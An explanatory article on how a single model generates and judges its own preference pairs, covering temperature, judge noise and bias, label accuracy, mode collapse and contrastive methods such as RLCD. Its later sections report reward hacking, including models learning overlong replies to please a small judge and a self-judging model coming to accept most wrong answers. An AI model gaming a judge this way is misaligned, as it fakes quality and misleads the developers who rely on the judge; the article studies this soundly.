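# Failure modes when one model at one temperature both generates and judges preference pairs

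## How a model generates and judges its own preference pairs

Preference training is one of the last stages in making a chatbot. A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, then learns to follow instructions from worked examples. Developers then train it on preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt, with the one judged better labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training makes answers like the chosen one more likely relative to answers like the rejected one.

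Human raters originally supplied the comparisons, but now a language model often does. In the most self-contained setup, the model being trained writes the candidate answers (the generator role) and then picks the better one (the judge role). Whether its labels carry any information about quality depends partly on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens in each role.

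### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." The model generates several answers, often four, which differ because it samples each token randomly. One might explain how air scatters blue light, and another might claim that the sky reflects the sea.

The judge then gets a prompt containing the question, one or more of the answers and instructions for assessing them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, from single-answer grading, where it scores each answer alone. Grading four candidates takes four calls, while comparing all six pairs in both orders takes twelve. But Zheng and colleagues point out that scoring answers separately can fail to capture a subtle difference between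 two particular answers.

When the judge gives scores, the usual rule labels the highest-scoring candidate as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes applying this rule to four answers per prompt for a Japanese model, then discarding pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) used a stricter filter, keeping a pair only if the candidates' composite scores differed by at least 1.0 and the chosen one had the longer final answer. This produced 12,204 pairs from 60,850 prompts for the smaller model, or about one prompt in five. Both projects drew candidates from their own models but used an outside judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for LLM-jp-4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash for CantoneseLLM v2.

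The last step is to train the model on the pairs. In self-rewarding training, the updated model then writes new answers, judges them, and is trained again.

### Where the practice came from, and why one model does both jobs

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, and to make it possible to change the training objective without collecting new labels. The assistant wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, usually one without chat training, then answered a multiple-choice question about which response better fitted a written principle, drawn at random from sixteen. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, about two-fifths of the total.

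*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that a model does. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this replacement in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). On summarization, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline trained on examples but not on preferences 71% of the time. The figure for the model trained on human labels was 73%, a difference small enough to be noise. When the team used a judge the same size as the model in training, the figure was 68%, or 59% after correcting for the greater length of the trained model's summaries. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint (the same saved weights), and evaluators preferred the result 66% of the time. That last experiment used the judge's scores directly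 in reinforcement learning and built no pairs, so it is better evidence for self-judging in general than for self-made preference pairs.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes using one model to both generate and judge responses, then repeating the cycle of generation, judging and training. Related arrangements are now common. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used V3's own votes as feedback when training it for general tasks where hard-coded checks were impractical. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude produces data for training later versions of Claude, including rankings of possible responses. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for training models to reason about sound, a copy of the model compares its own lines of reasoning with one another.

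The most obvious reason to have a model judge its own answers is cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones at 2023 prices. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, add that outside supervision is limited in availability, consistency and coverage, and a model that labels its own answers needs none. An outside model would also be cheap, but a developer already using the strongest model it can get has no better judge available. Another reason, given in *AudioRSI*, is that a judge copied from the generator keeps its standard close to what the generator can do.

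The drawback is that the judge can be no better than the model in training. When Lee and colleagues compared AI labels with human preferences on summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest, where chance would give 50%. The smallest was the size they were training, and it still produced an improvement, so a weak judge can still help. But Zhu and colleagues describe the record of self-rewarding training as mixed, with the same recipe helping in some settings and causing collapse in others.

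### Temperature and top-p

At each step a language model assigns every possible next token a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature enters there. In the form given by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

where $u_i$ is the token's score, $T$ is the temperature and the sum runs over all the tokens. Take three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The order never changes, only how evenly the model spreads its choice. Two independent draws land on the same token 51% of the time at temperature 1 and 77% of the time at 0.5, which is why a low temperature tends to give similar answers. As the temperature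 approaches zero the top token wins every time, a procedure that practitioners call greedy decoding.

Most pipelines combine temperature with top-p (nucleus) sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. With $p$ at 0.9, this removes the third token in the example at either temperature.

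### Three ways to read a verdict

The judge usually gives its verdict in a single token, such as "1" or "2" for the better answer, or a digit for a score. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.6 and "2" a probability of 0.4. A pipeline can use these probabilities in three ways.

The model can sample its verdict. At temperature 0.7, it would output "2" in about 36 of every 100 repeats on the same two answers. At temperature 0.1, that would fall to about 2 in 100, and adding a top-p of 0.9 would eliminate those.

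The judge can take the most likely token, which in this example is always "1". Asking again then gives the same verdict, but the label doesn't show that the two verdicts had similar probabilities.

The model can also keep the probabilities it assigns to each possible judgment. Bai and colleagues compared the probabilities of "(A)" and "(B)" and used the result as a soft label, a target such as 0.6 rather than 1. Lee and colleagues did the same with "1" and "2", running each pair in both orders and averaging the results. With a numerical scale, the equivalent is an average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

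Temperature adds randomness to the verdict itself only when the pipeline samples the verdict. In the third method, temperature can still sharpen or flatten the probabilities, but the same text and temperature give the same probabilities.

How the verdict is read from the judge's probabilities affects accuracy as well as repeatability. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most likely verdict with the probability-weighted mean on two sets of human-labelled pairs, across four judges and several prompt formats. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Much of the problem with using only the most likely score is that it produces ties even when the rest of the probabilities contain information about which answer is better. On a nine-point scale, the small model Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same most likely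 score in 35% of pairs from one of the sets, and the mean was still right on 69% of those pairs.

Many judge prompts ask for an explanation before the verdict, and the explanation usually ends up favoring one side. Bai and colleagues found that the verdict probabilities were then close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated, and they got better results by clamping them to between 40% and 60%. Wang and colleagues likewise measured a narrower spread of scores after reasoning. Sampling the explanation also reintroduces randomness, since a different explanation can lead to a different verdict however the pipeline reads the final token. Lee and colleagues avoided this by generating the judge's reasoning at temperature zero.

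### What the two roles can share

"The model judges its own answers" describes several setups, because the generator and judge can share weights, temperature, prompt, context, or any combination of these.

In the loop that Zhu and colleagues study, the generator and judge share one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so every update to the generator also changes the judge. In the same-checkpoint experiment by Lee and colleagues, the generator and judge started with identical weights, but training changed only the generator.

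Temperature is a separate choice. Yuan and colleagues sampled both answers and verdicts at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9, which is the fully shared case. Zhu and colleagues sampled answers at 0.7 but verdicts at 0.1. At 0.7, a token that scores one point higher than its rival is about four times as likely to be sampled as that rival; at 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely. Lee and colleagues sampled answers at 0.9 and did not sample verdicts at all.

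The prompts normally differ, since a judge needs instructions that a generator does not, but they can overlap. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, worried that two answers to one plain prompt would vary too little. They wrote a pair of opposed instructions, one demanding strict ethical conduct and the other permitting anything, and generated one answer under each. The same two instructions then did the judging. With $q$ for the question, $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the answers, $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the strict and permissive instructions, and $\pi$ for the probability that the model assigns to an answer, the score is

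$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}$$

A positive $R$ means the strict instruction favours the first answer more than it favours the second. The judge doesn't write a verdict, so no verdict is sampled.

Context is the text the model is given when it judges. *Constitutional AI* uses two kinds of context. In its first stage, the model criticized its own response in the same conversation where it had written it. In the second, the feedback model was given the two responses in a fresh prompt, as options in a multiple-choice question.

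### From verdicts to training

To learn from comparisons, a training method needs some account of how quality produces a label. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number for how good it is, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

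Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers, $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward for a prompt, because any constant added to both rewards cancels.

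The older approach fits a separate reward model to the labels and then runs reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. They start from the usual goal of that reinforcement learning: earn high reward, but pay a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The best possible model $\pi$ under that goal satisfies

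$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ is a normalizing term that would be very expensive to compute. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

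$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\Big], \quad\text{where}\quad h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$. The term $h(y)$ compares an answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ with its probability under the reference model, and is positive if the answer is more likely under $\pi_\theta$. The loss therefore falls as $h(y_w)$ increases relative to $h(y_l)$.

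When training begins from the reference model, $h$ is zero for both answers and every pair contributes the same loss, $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the pair's loss falls to about 0.63. These losses are the same whether the judge scored the two answers 5 and 1 or 4.1 and 4.0, because the standard loss uses the order of the answers but not the gap between their scores. Some variants include the gap. Liu and colleagues, for example, subtract a capped multiple of their score $R$ inside the logistic function, so a pair with a wider gap needs a larger shift to reach the same loss.

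## What the preference signal is and how it can be lost

The standard DPO loss uses only the order of the two answers, so the labels help only if they rank the better answer first more often than chance.

### Quality, bias and noise

Write the score that a judge gives an answer as

$$s = q + b + e$$

Here $q$ is the answer's true quality, expressed on the judge's scale. The bias $b$ is error that stays the same every time the judge scores that answer, such as a bonus for length. The noise $e$ is random error that changes from one judgment to the next and averages to zero. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, use a similar split to study benchmark scores, with an extra term for each prompt's difficulty.

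For a preference pair, only the difference between the two scores counts:

$$s_1 - s_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + (b_1 - b_2) + (e_1 - e_2)$$

Anything that shifts both answers' scores equally, such as an easy prompt or a lenient judge, cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Bias therefore matters only when it favors one of the two answers. A judge that compares the answers directly gives no scores, but the same analysis applies if its verdict represents the sign of the score difference.

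### How often the label is right

Let $Q$ be the standard deviation of quality among the generator's answers to one prompt, and $N$ the standard deviation of the judge's noise. Suppose there is no bias, quality and noise are normally distributed, and the two candidates are independent. The quality difference then has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,Q$ and the noise difference $\sqrt{2}\,N$. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives two independent standard normal variables, $x$ for quality and $y$ for noise. The label is correct when $x$ and $Qx + Ny$ have the same sign.

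Now plot $(x, y)$ as a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely, because two independent standard normals have a circular distribution. By symmetry it is enough to look at the half where $x$ is positive, meaning that the first answer is better. That half covers 180 degrees, from straight down to straight up. The label is right whenever $y > -(Q/N)\,x$, which is the region above a line sloping down at an angle of $\arctan(Q/N)$. The correct directions therefore cover $90° + \arctan(Q/N)$ out of 180°. In radians,

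$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{Q}{N}$$

With no spread in quality this is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the noise goes to zero.

If answers to the same prompt typically vary by 0.2 points in quality on a five-point scale, and the judge's score for a given answer varies by 0.6, the ratio of quality spread to judge noise is one third and 60% of the labels are correct. Averaging nine independent judgments of each answer would improve the ratio by dividing the noise by $\sqrt{9} = 3$, and a more varied generator might improve it by tripling the spread.

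| Quality spread $Q$ | Judgments averaged | Remaining noise | Ratio | Correct labels | Average lead of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 60% | 0.07 points |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.2 | 1 | 75% | 0.16 points |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 75% | 0.48 points |
| 0.6 | 9 | 0.2 | 3 | 90% | 0.64 points |

The last column is the average true quality of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, which under the same assumptions equals $2Q^2/\sqrt{\pi(Q^2+N^2)}$. Widening the spread in quality and averaging repeated judgments can both raise label accuracy to 75%, but the wider spread gives the model three times as large a difference to learn from. Reaching 95% from the same starting point by averaging alone would take about 360 judgments of every answer.

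These values of $Q$ and $N$ are made up but not extreme. *CyclicJudge* reports variances on MindEval, a benchmark of ten-turn mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5. For GPT-5.2, they imply a $Q$ of about 0.22 and an $N$ of about 0.45, which would make 64% of labels correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose conversations differed less in quality, they imply a $Q$ of about 0.04 and an $N$ of about 0.25, which would make 56% correct. The true noise is probably lower, because the variance used here for $N$ also includes stable disagreements among the five judges about particular answers.

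### What the formula assumes

The formula is an illustration, and real judges depart from it in several ways. It treats quality as a single number, but a preference compresses helpfulness, correctness, safety and other criteria into one comparison, as Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. It also treats scores as continuous, so it leaves out ties, which *IPO* (2025) found to be common when models score answers from 1 to 5.

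The exact shape of the noise seems to matter little. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, analyze a similar model in which quality is normally distributed but the judge's errors follow the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. They calculate that a tenfold increase in the square of the ratio raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%. For the same increase from the same starting point, the arctangent formula gives 85%. They conclude that the judge's ability and the diversity of the answers are "always coupled", so improving either one improves the labels.

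The assumption that noise is the same for every pair is less well supported. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) reports that a pairwise judge was right in 55.1% of comparisons when the quality gap was one point, 63.5% at two points and 64.4% at three, but only 56.2% at four. If noise were constant, accuracy would keep rising as the gap grew. However, the four-point group had only 53 pairs, so the drop may be due to chance.

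The formula describes two answers drawn at random. Many pipelines instead pair the highest- and lowest-scoring of four answers, which tend to be further apart. With the $Q$ and $N$ from the first row of the table, about 68% of labels are then correct, compared with 60% for random pairs. Label accuracy still depends only on the ratio of $Q$ to $N$.

### One temperature, two effects

Suppose one temperature governs both roles and the pipeline samples its verdicts. Raising the temperature makes the answers vary more, which may increase $Q$, and the verdicts vary more, which increases $N$. If both double, to 0.4 and 1.2, the ratio is still one third and 60% of labels are still correct. A developer who lowers the temperature to steady the judge may likewise reduce $Q$ in the same proportion as $N$.

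$Q$ and $N$ need not change in proportion. Extra randomness may change an answer's wording without changing its quality, in which case $N$ grows and $Q$ does not. If the judge samples neither its explanation nor its verdict, a higher temperature adds no noise. The formula doesn't determine which of these happens in practice, but it shows that neither the variety of the answers nor the steadiness of the judge is informative on its own.

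### Why averaging leaves bias in place

The average of $n$ scores for one answer is $q + b$ plus the average of $n$ noise terms. If those terms are independent, their average has standard deviation $N/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. The bias $b$ is the same in every score, so averaging does not reduce it.

For one particular pair, write $\Delta q$ for the quality lead of the better answer and $\Delta b$ for the bias in its favor, which is negative if the judge leans toward the worse answer. The chance of a correct label after averaging $n$ judgments is

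$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta q + \Delta b}{\sqrt{2}\,N/\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Say the better answer leads by 0.2 points, but the worse one is longer and gets a length bonus of 0.5. With $N$ at 0.6, a single judgment is right 36% of the time. The average of nine is right 14% of the time. Averaging has made the wrong label more dependable.

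Bias limits how much averaging can improve the labels across a whole dataset. If bias is normally distributed across answers with standard deviation $B$ and is unrelated to quality, the arctangent formula still holds with $\sqrt{B^2 + N^2/n}$ in place of $N$. In the running example, if $B$ is 0.2, one judgment gives 60% correct labels and nine give 70%, but no number of judgments gives more than 75%.

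Some judges appear to gain little accuracy from repeated votes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated verdicts at temperature 0.7 and took the majority. On LLMBar, a set of 419 adversarial comparisons, the small model Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between the errors of repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. At that accuracy, a correlation of 0.95 implies that two votes on the same pair disagree only about once in 40 pairs, so nearly all of the error is bias in the sense used here. For judges from the MiniMax family the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, so more of their error could be noise. An adversarial test probably contains more consistent errors than ordinary prompts do, but the result shows that a judge sampled at 0.7 is not necessarily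 mostly noisy.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

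$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The judges ran at temperature zero, so sampling did not contribute to the correlation. If the nine judgments in the running example were also equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, accuracy would rise from 60% to about 65%, not 75%.

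### Three ways to lose the signal

In terms of $\Delta q$, $\Delta b$ and $N$, a pair can fail to carry a preference signal in three ways.

The quality gap $\Delta q$ may be zero or too small to matter. Neither answer is then meaningfully better, so no preference label is correct and a perfect judge would return a tie. An imperfect judge may still produce a label, and even repeat it, if its bias favors one of the answers.

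The labels may be nearly random even though one answer is better. This happens when $\Delta q + \Delta b$ is small compared with $N$, so repeated judgments split almost evenly. If the sum has the right sign, enough independent judgments will recover the correct label.

Labels can also be repeatable but misdirected, meaning that the judge gives the same verdict each time but bases it on $\Delta b$ rather than $\Delta q$. Some misdirected labels are correct by coincidence, as when a judge that favors length sees a pair in which the longer answer is also better. Misdirection is therefore easiest to see in pairs where the worse answer has more of the favored feature.

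Missing gaps need different candidates, random labels need more judgments, and misdirected labels need a different judge or a different way of judging.

The first case is a pair of paraphrases that both explain to the ten-year-old that air scatters blue light. If neither is noticeably clearer, there is no quality gap, however different the wording. Pairs like this may be common. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen answers per prompt from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3. On story prompts, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning version, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On grade-school math problems, the sixteen answers from the final models amounted to about 1.3 distinct ones.

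Suppose both answers claim that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. If they are otherwise equal, this pair also has no quality gap. The judge may accept the claim and overrate both answers, but the error cancels, and even a judge that rejected the claim could not produce a useful label. If one answer is better organized, the pair does have a gap, and the label can teach organization but not the correct explanation. If a third candidate gives the correct explanation and is compared with one of these answers, the judge's error no longer cancels, and the label may favor the wrong one.

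The two answers in the last pair are nearly identical, but one ends "17 × 24 = 408" and the other "17 × 24 = 418". Only the first is correct, so the quality gap is large even though the text is similar. Whether the signal survives depends on the judge. If the judge overlooks the differing digit, its expected scores for the two answers are equal and any label is random. If it reliably favors 418 for some other reason, the wrong answer is labeled as better.

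A model can easily miss such errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accept or reject its own answers to grade-school math problems. It accepted 96% of the correct answers, but also 65% of the wrong ones. If its verdicts on two answers were independent, it would accept both answers in about 63% of pairs with one right and one wrong, and those pairs would yield no preference.

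### Mode collapse and reward hacking

Mode collapse, one of two better-known problems that often accompany a lost signal, is a property of the generator's outputs. *PRISM* (2026) describes it as a concentration of outputs on a small set of familiar meanings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines it as outputs that are, on average, more similar to one another than those of the target the model is meant to match. It also finds that some models have the opposite problem, with outputs less similar to one another than the target's.

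Preference signal is a property of the labels. A collapsed generator that always uses the same method but sometimes makes arithmetic errors still produces pairs with large quality gaps, while a varied one that writes ten equally good poems produces pairs with no gap. Karouzos and colleagues distinguish variety lost because a model stopped giving wrong answers from variety lost among the correct ones. Loss among correct answers accounted for 83% of the total on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a set of programming problems. When a model stops giving wrong answers, its pairs no longer differ in correctness, even though the model has improved.

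Reward hacking is a change in the model's behavior during training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. A judge can be biased without being used in training, but reward hacking begins when training rewards the generator for appealing to that bias. The generator can't exploit pure noise, because noise doesn't make any type of answer win more often than its quality warrants.

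Mode collapse can remove the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers. *PRISM* notes that once samples converge, feedback comes from repeated variants of one solution and improvement stalls. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama 3.1 8B and had an outside model, GPT-4o-mini, score the pairs. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. They attribute this to falling diversity, but the gap would also shrink if rejected answers improved faster than chosen ones, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

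Bias can in turn cause mode collapse. People who label preferences tend to favor answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct ones, according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Training on such labels rewards conventional answers, and collecting more of them doesn't help. Reward hacking can also cause mode collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes models that settle on a narrow range of high-scoring outputs, which scoring each answer individually can't reveal.

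The best-documented failure is reward hacking that exploits a judge's bias. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small Qwen judge learned to write implausibly long replies, apparently because the judge preferred length. Adding a length-based reward led to other exploits.

Zhou followed the process in a model that generated answers, judged them and trained on the resulting pairs. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In a control run, labels based on the true answers raised accuracy slightly without inflating acceptance, so the inflation came from the judge's labels rather than the training method. The acceptance rates suggest that, because four in five answers were wrong at the start, most pairs matched an accepted wrong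 answer with a rejected wrong one. The model could learn from such pairs only what gets an answer accepted.

Training also depleted the judge's signal. By the end, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers and still about 96% of correct ones. Under the same independence assumption as before, it would now accept both answers in a right-wrong pair 87% of the time, up from 63%.

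## When the two candidates are too similar

The most basic way to lose the signal is to generate two answers of about the same quality. When a model answers the same prompt twice, both answers come from the same probability distribution, so any gap in quality between them is due to chance. If quality is normally distributed, as before, the average gap is about 1.13 times $Q$, the standard deviation of quality among answers to that prompt.

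### Why samples from one prompt come out alike

A low temperature makes two samples more likely to begin with the same words. If the model chose every token from the three in the earlier example, with scores 2, 1 and 0, two answers would share their first five tokens about 3% of the time at temperature 1 and 26% at temperature 0.5. Shared openings may be more common in real models. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) cites reports that answers sampled from the model being trained usually share an opening.

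A shared opening can bring two answers closer in quality, because the first few words determine much of what follows. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that refused a prompt asking for an account of a specific event, but wrote a detailed account when it had to continue from "A few years ago", the opening of a stronger model's answer. They then had Gemma-2-9B continue from the first few tokens of answers by the much larger Qwen2.5-72B across a whole dataset. The average score from a separate reward model was 0.147 for Gemma's own answers, 0.150 for its answers with four borrowed tokens, and 0.151 for Qwen's answers, so four tokens closed most of the gap.

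Wang and colleagues also scored the first 100 tokens of answers by Llama-3-8B, and found a correlation of 0.81 with the scores of the full answers. This probably overstates how much the opening determines an answer's quality. The calculation seems to pool different prompts, some of which get higher scores for both openings and full answers, and it includes answers shorter than 100 tokens, for which the two scores are identical.

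Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, further narrows the range of candidates. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger models produce less variety of meaning than smaller ones after post-training, but not before it. Variety also falls as the number of post-training examples grows. The proposed explanation is that larger models fit the post-training data more tightly, and those data cover a narrower range of meanings than the pretraining text. Karouzos and colleagues found that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights, not in the step-by-step reasoning format, and that the same training method reduced variety differently depending on the data.

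If the diversity was lost in the weights, changing the sampler may not recover much of it. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. The branching factor is much lower in models trained to be assistants than in base models, and it declines as an answer goes on. Moving from nearly greedy decoding to high temperatures usually changed the assistants' benchmark performance by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for base models. The softmax formula shows why, because if the top token's logit is five points above that of the only alternative, the model picks the alternative 0.7% of the time at temperature 1 and still only 3.4% at 1.5.

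### Different wording, similar quality

Two answers can share almost no words and still be no better or worse than each other. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. One sampled answer suggested posting the claim in a tweet, and the other suggested a more general insult. Both helped the user do harm. The judge still gave the second a 58% chance of being better, a stronger preference than it had for about 60% of the pairs in that dataset.

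Measuring this kind of similarity requires comparing how answers score instead of how they are worded. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They gave each answer five scores, four for citing the right paragraphs and one for the final answer. They counted two answers as distinct only if at least one score differed, so a paraphrase with the same citations and final answer didn't count as distinct.

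GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards an answer for beating the other answers to the same prompt. Before Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO, at least two answers had different sets of scores in 45.4% of groups of three sampled at temperature 0.7. After training, this fell to 10.8%.

These figures also limit how often two answers can differ. When three answers are not all the same, at least two of the three possible pairs differ. The share of differing pairs must therefore be between two-thirds of the group figure and the full figure, which gives 30% to 45% before training and 7% to 11% after. By this measure, about nine in ten pairs from the trained model would have no quality gap. Some of those pairs could still differ in ways the five scores don't measure, such as clarity.

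The contrast was even greater in a maze task, where answers were scored on reaching the exit, collecting two kinds of item and avoiding lava. The average distance between the scores of two answers fell from 0.905 before GRPO to 0.003 after it. The best of 30 answers from the trained model was no better on average than the best of three.

The model had also improved. On MuSiQue, the average score of the best of three answers rose from 0.31 to 0.71, and many of the original answers had scored zero on everything. Two equally good answers are as useless for a preference pair as two equally bad ones, but only the bad ones mean the model still has an obvious weakness.

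### Contrasting prompts instead of repeated samples

Yang and colleagues were early to argue that this similarity is a weakness of RLAIF itself. They argue that AI labels are somewhat noisier than human ones, and that two answers sampled from the same prompt are often so close in quality that the noise overwhelms the difference. Their remedy, reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD), gives the generator two versions of each prompt. One might describe the coming reply as an "ethical and moral response" and the other as an "unethical and immoral response". The two prompts are otherwise worded as similarly as possible, so that the answers differ mainly in the intended quality. RLCD labels the answer to the positive version as chosen and the other as rejected, without consulting a judge.

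In the RLAIF baseline, one LLaMA model wrote both answers from the same prompt and then judged them, all at temperature 1. This is close to the fully shared setup, but the label was the probability the judge assigned to each option, not a sampled verdict. Both methods then used the labels to train a preference model to score answers, and trained LLaMA-7B on those scores by reinforcement learning. The team made the preference data with either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B, so one model filled every role only in the 7B runs.

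The table compares models trained with RLCD to models trained with ordinary RLAIF and with a variant that kept RLCD's pairs but had the judge relabel them. In each test, people compared 200 pairs of outputs and gave the two methods scores that add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. GPT-4 compared 1,000 pairs.

| RLCD compared with | Data from | Evaluator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
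|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 7B | People (score out of 9) | 5.62 | 4.64 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
| RLAIF | 30B | People (score out of 9) | 4.71 | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| RLAIF | 7B | GPT-4 (RLCD preferred) | 84.8% | 71.0% | 85.4% | 78.5% |
| RLAIF | 30B | GPT-4 (RLCD preferred) | 60.3% | 55.3% | 47.8% | 35.9% |
| Relabeled pairs | 7B | GPT-4 (RLCD preferred) | 86.0% | 75.8% | 86.3% | 88.8% |
| Relabeled pairs | 30B | GPT-4 (RLCD preferred) | 54.6% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 36.4% |

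With data from the 7B model, RLCD won every comparison with RLAIF, most of them easily. With data from the 30B model, people found the two methods nearly equal, and GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's story outlines by almost two to one.

Two further tests at 7B rule out simple explanations for RLCD's advantage over RLAIF. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD between 71% and 88% of the time when RLAIF's probabilities were turned into win-or-lose labels. It preferred RLCD between 71% and 90% of the time when both RLAIF answers were sampled from the positive prompt, so a better prompt alone was not enough and the contrast between the prompts mattered.

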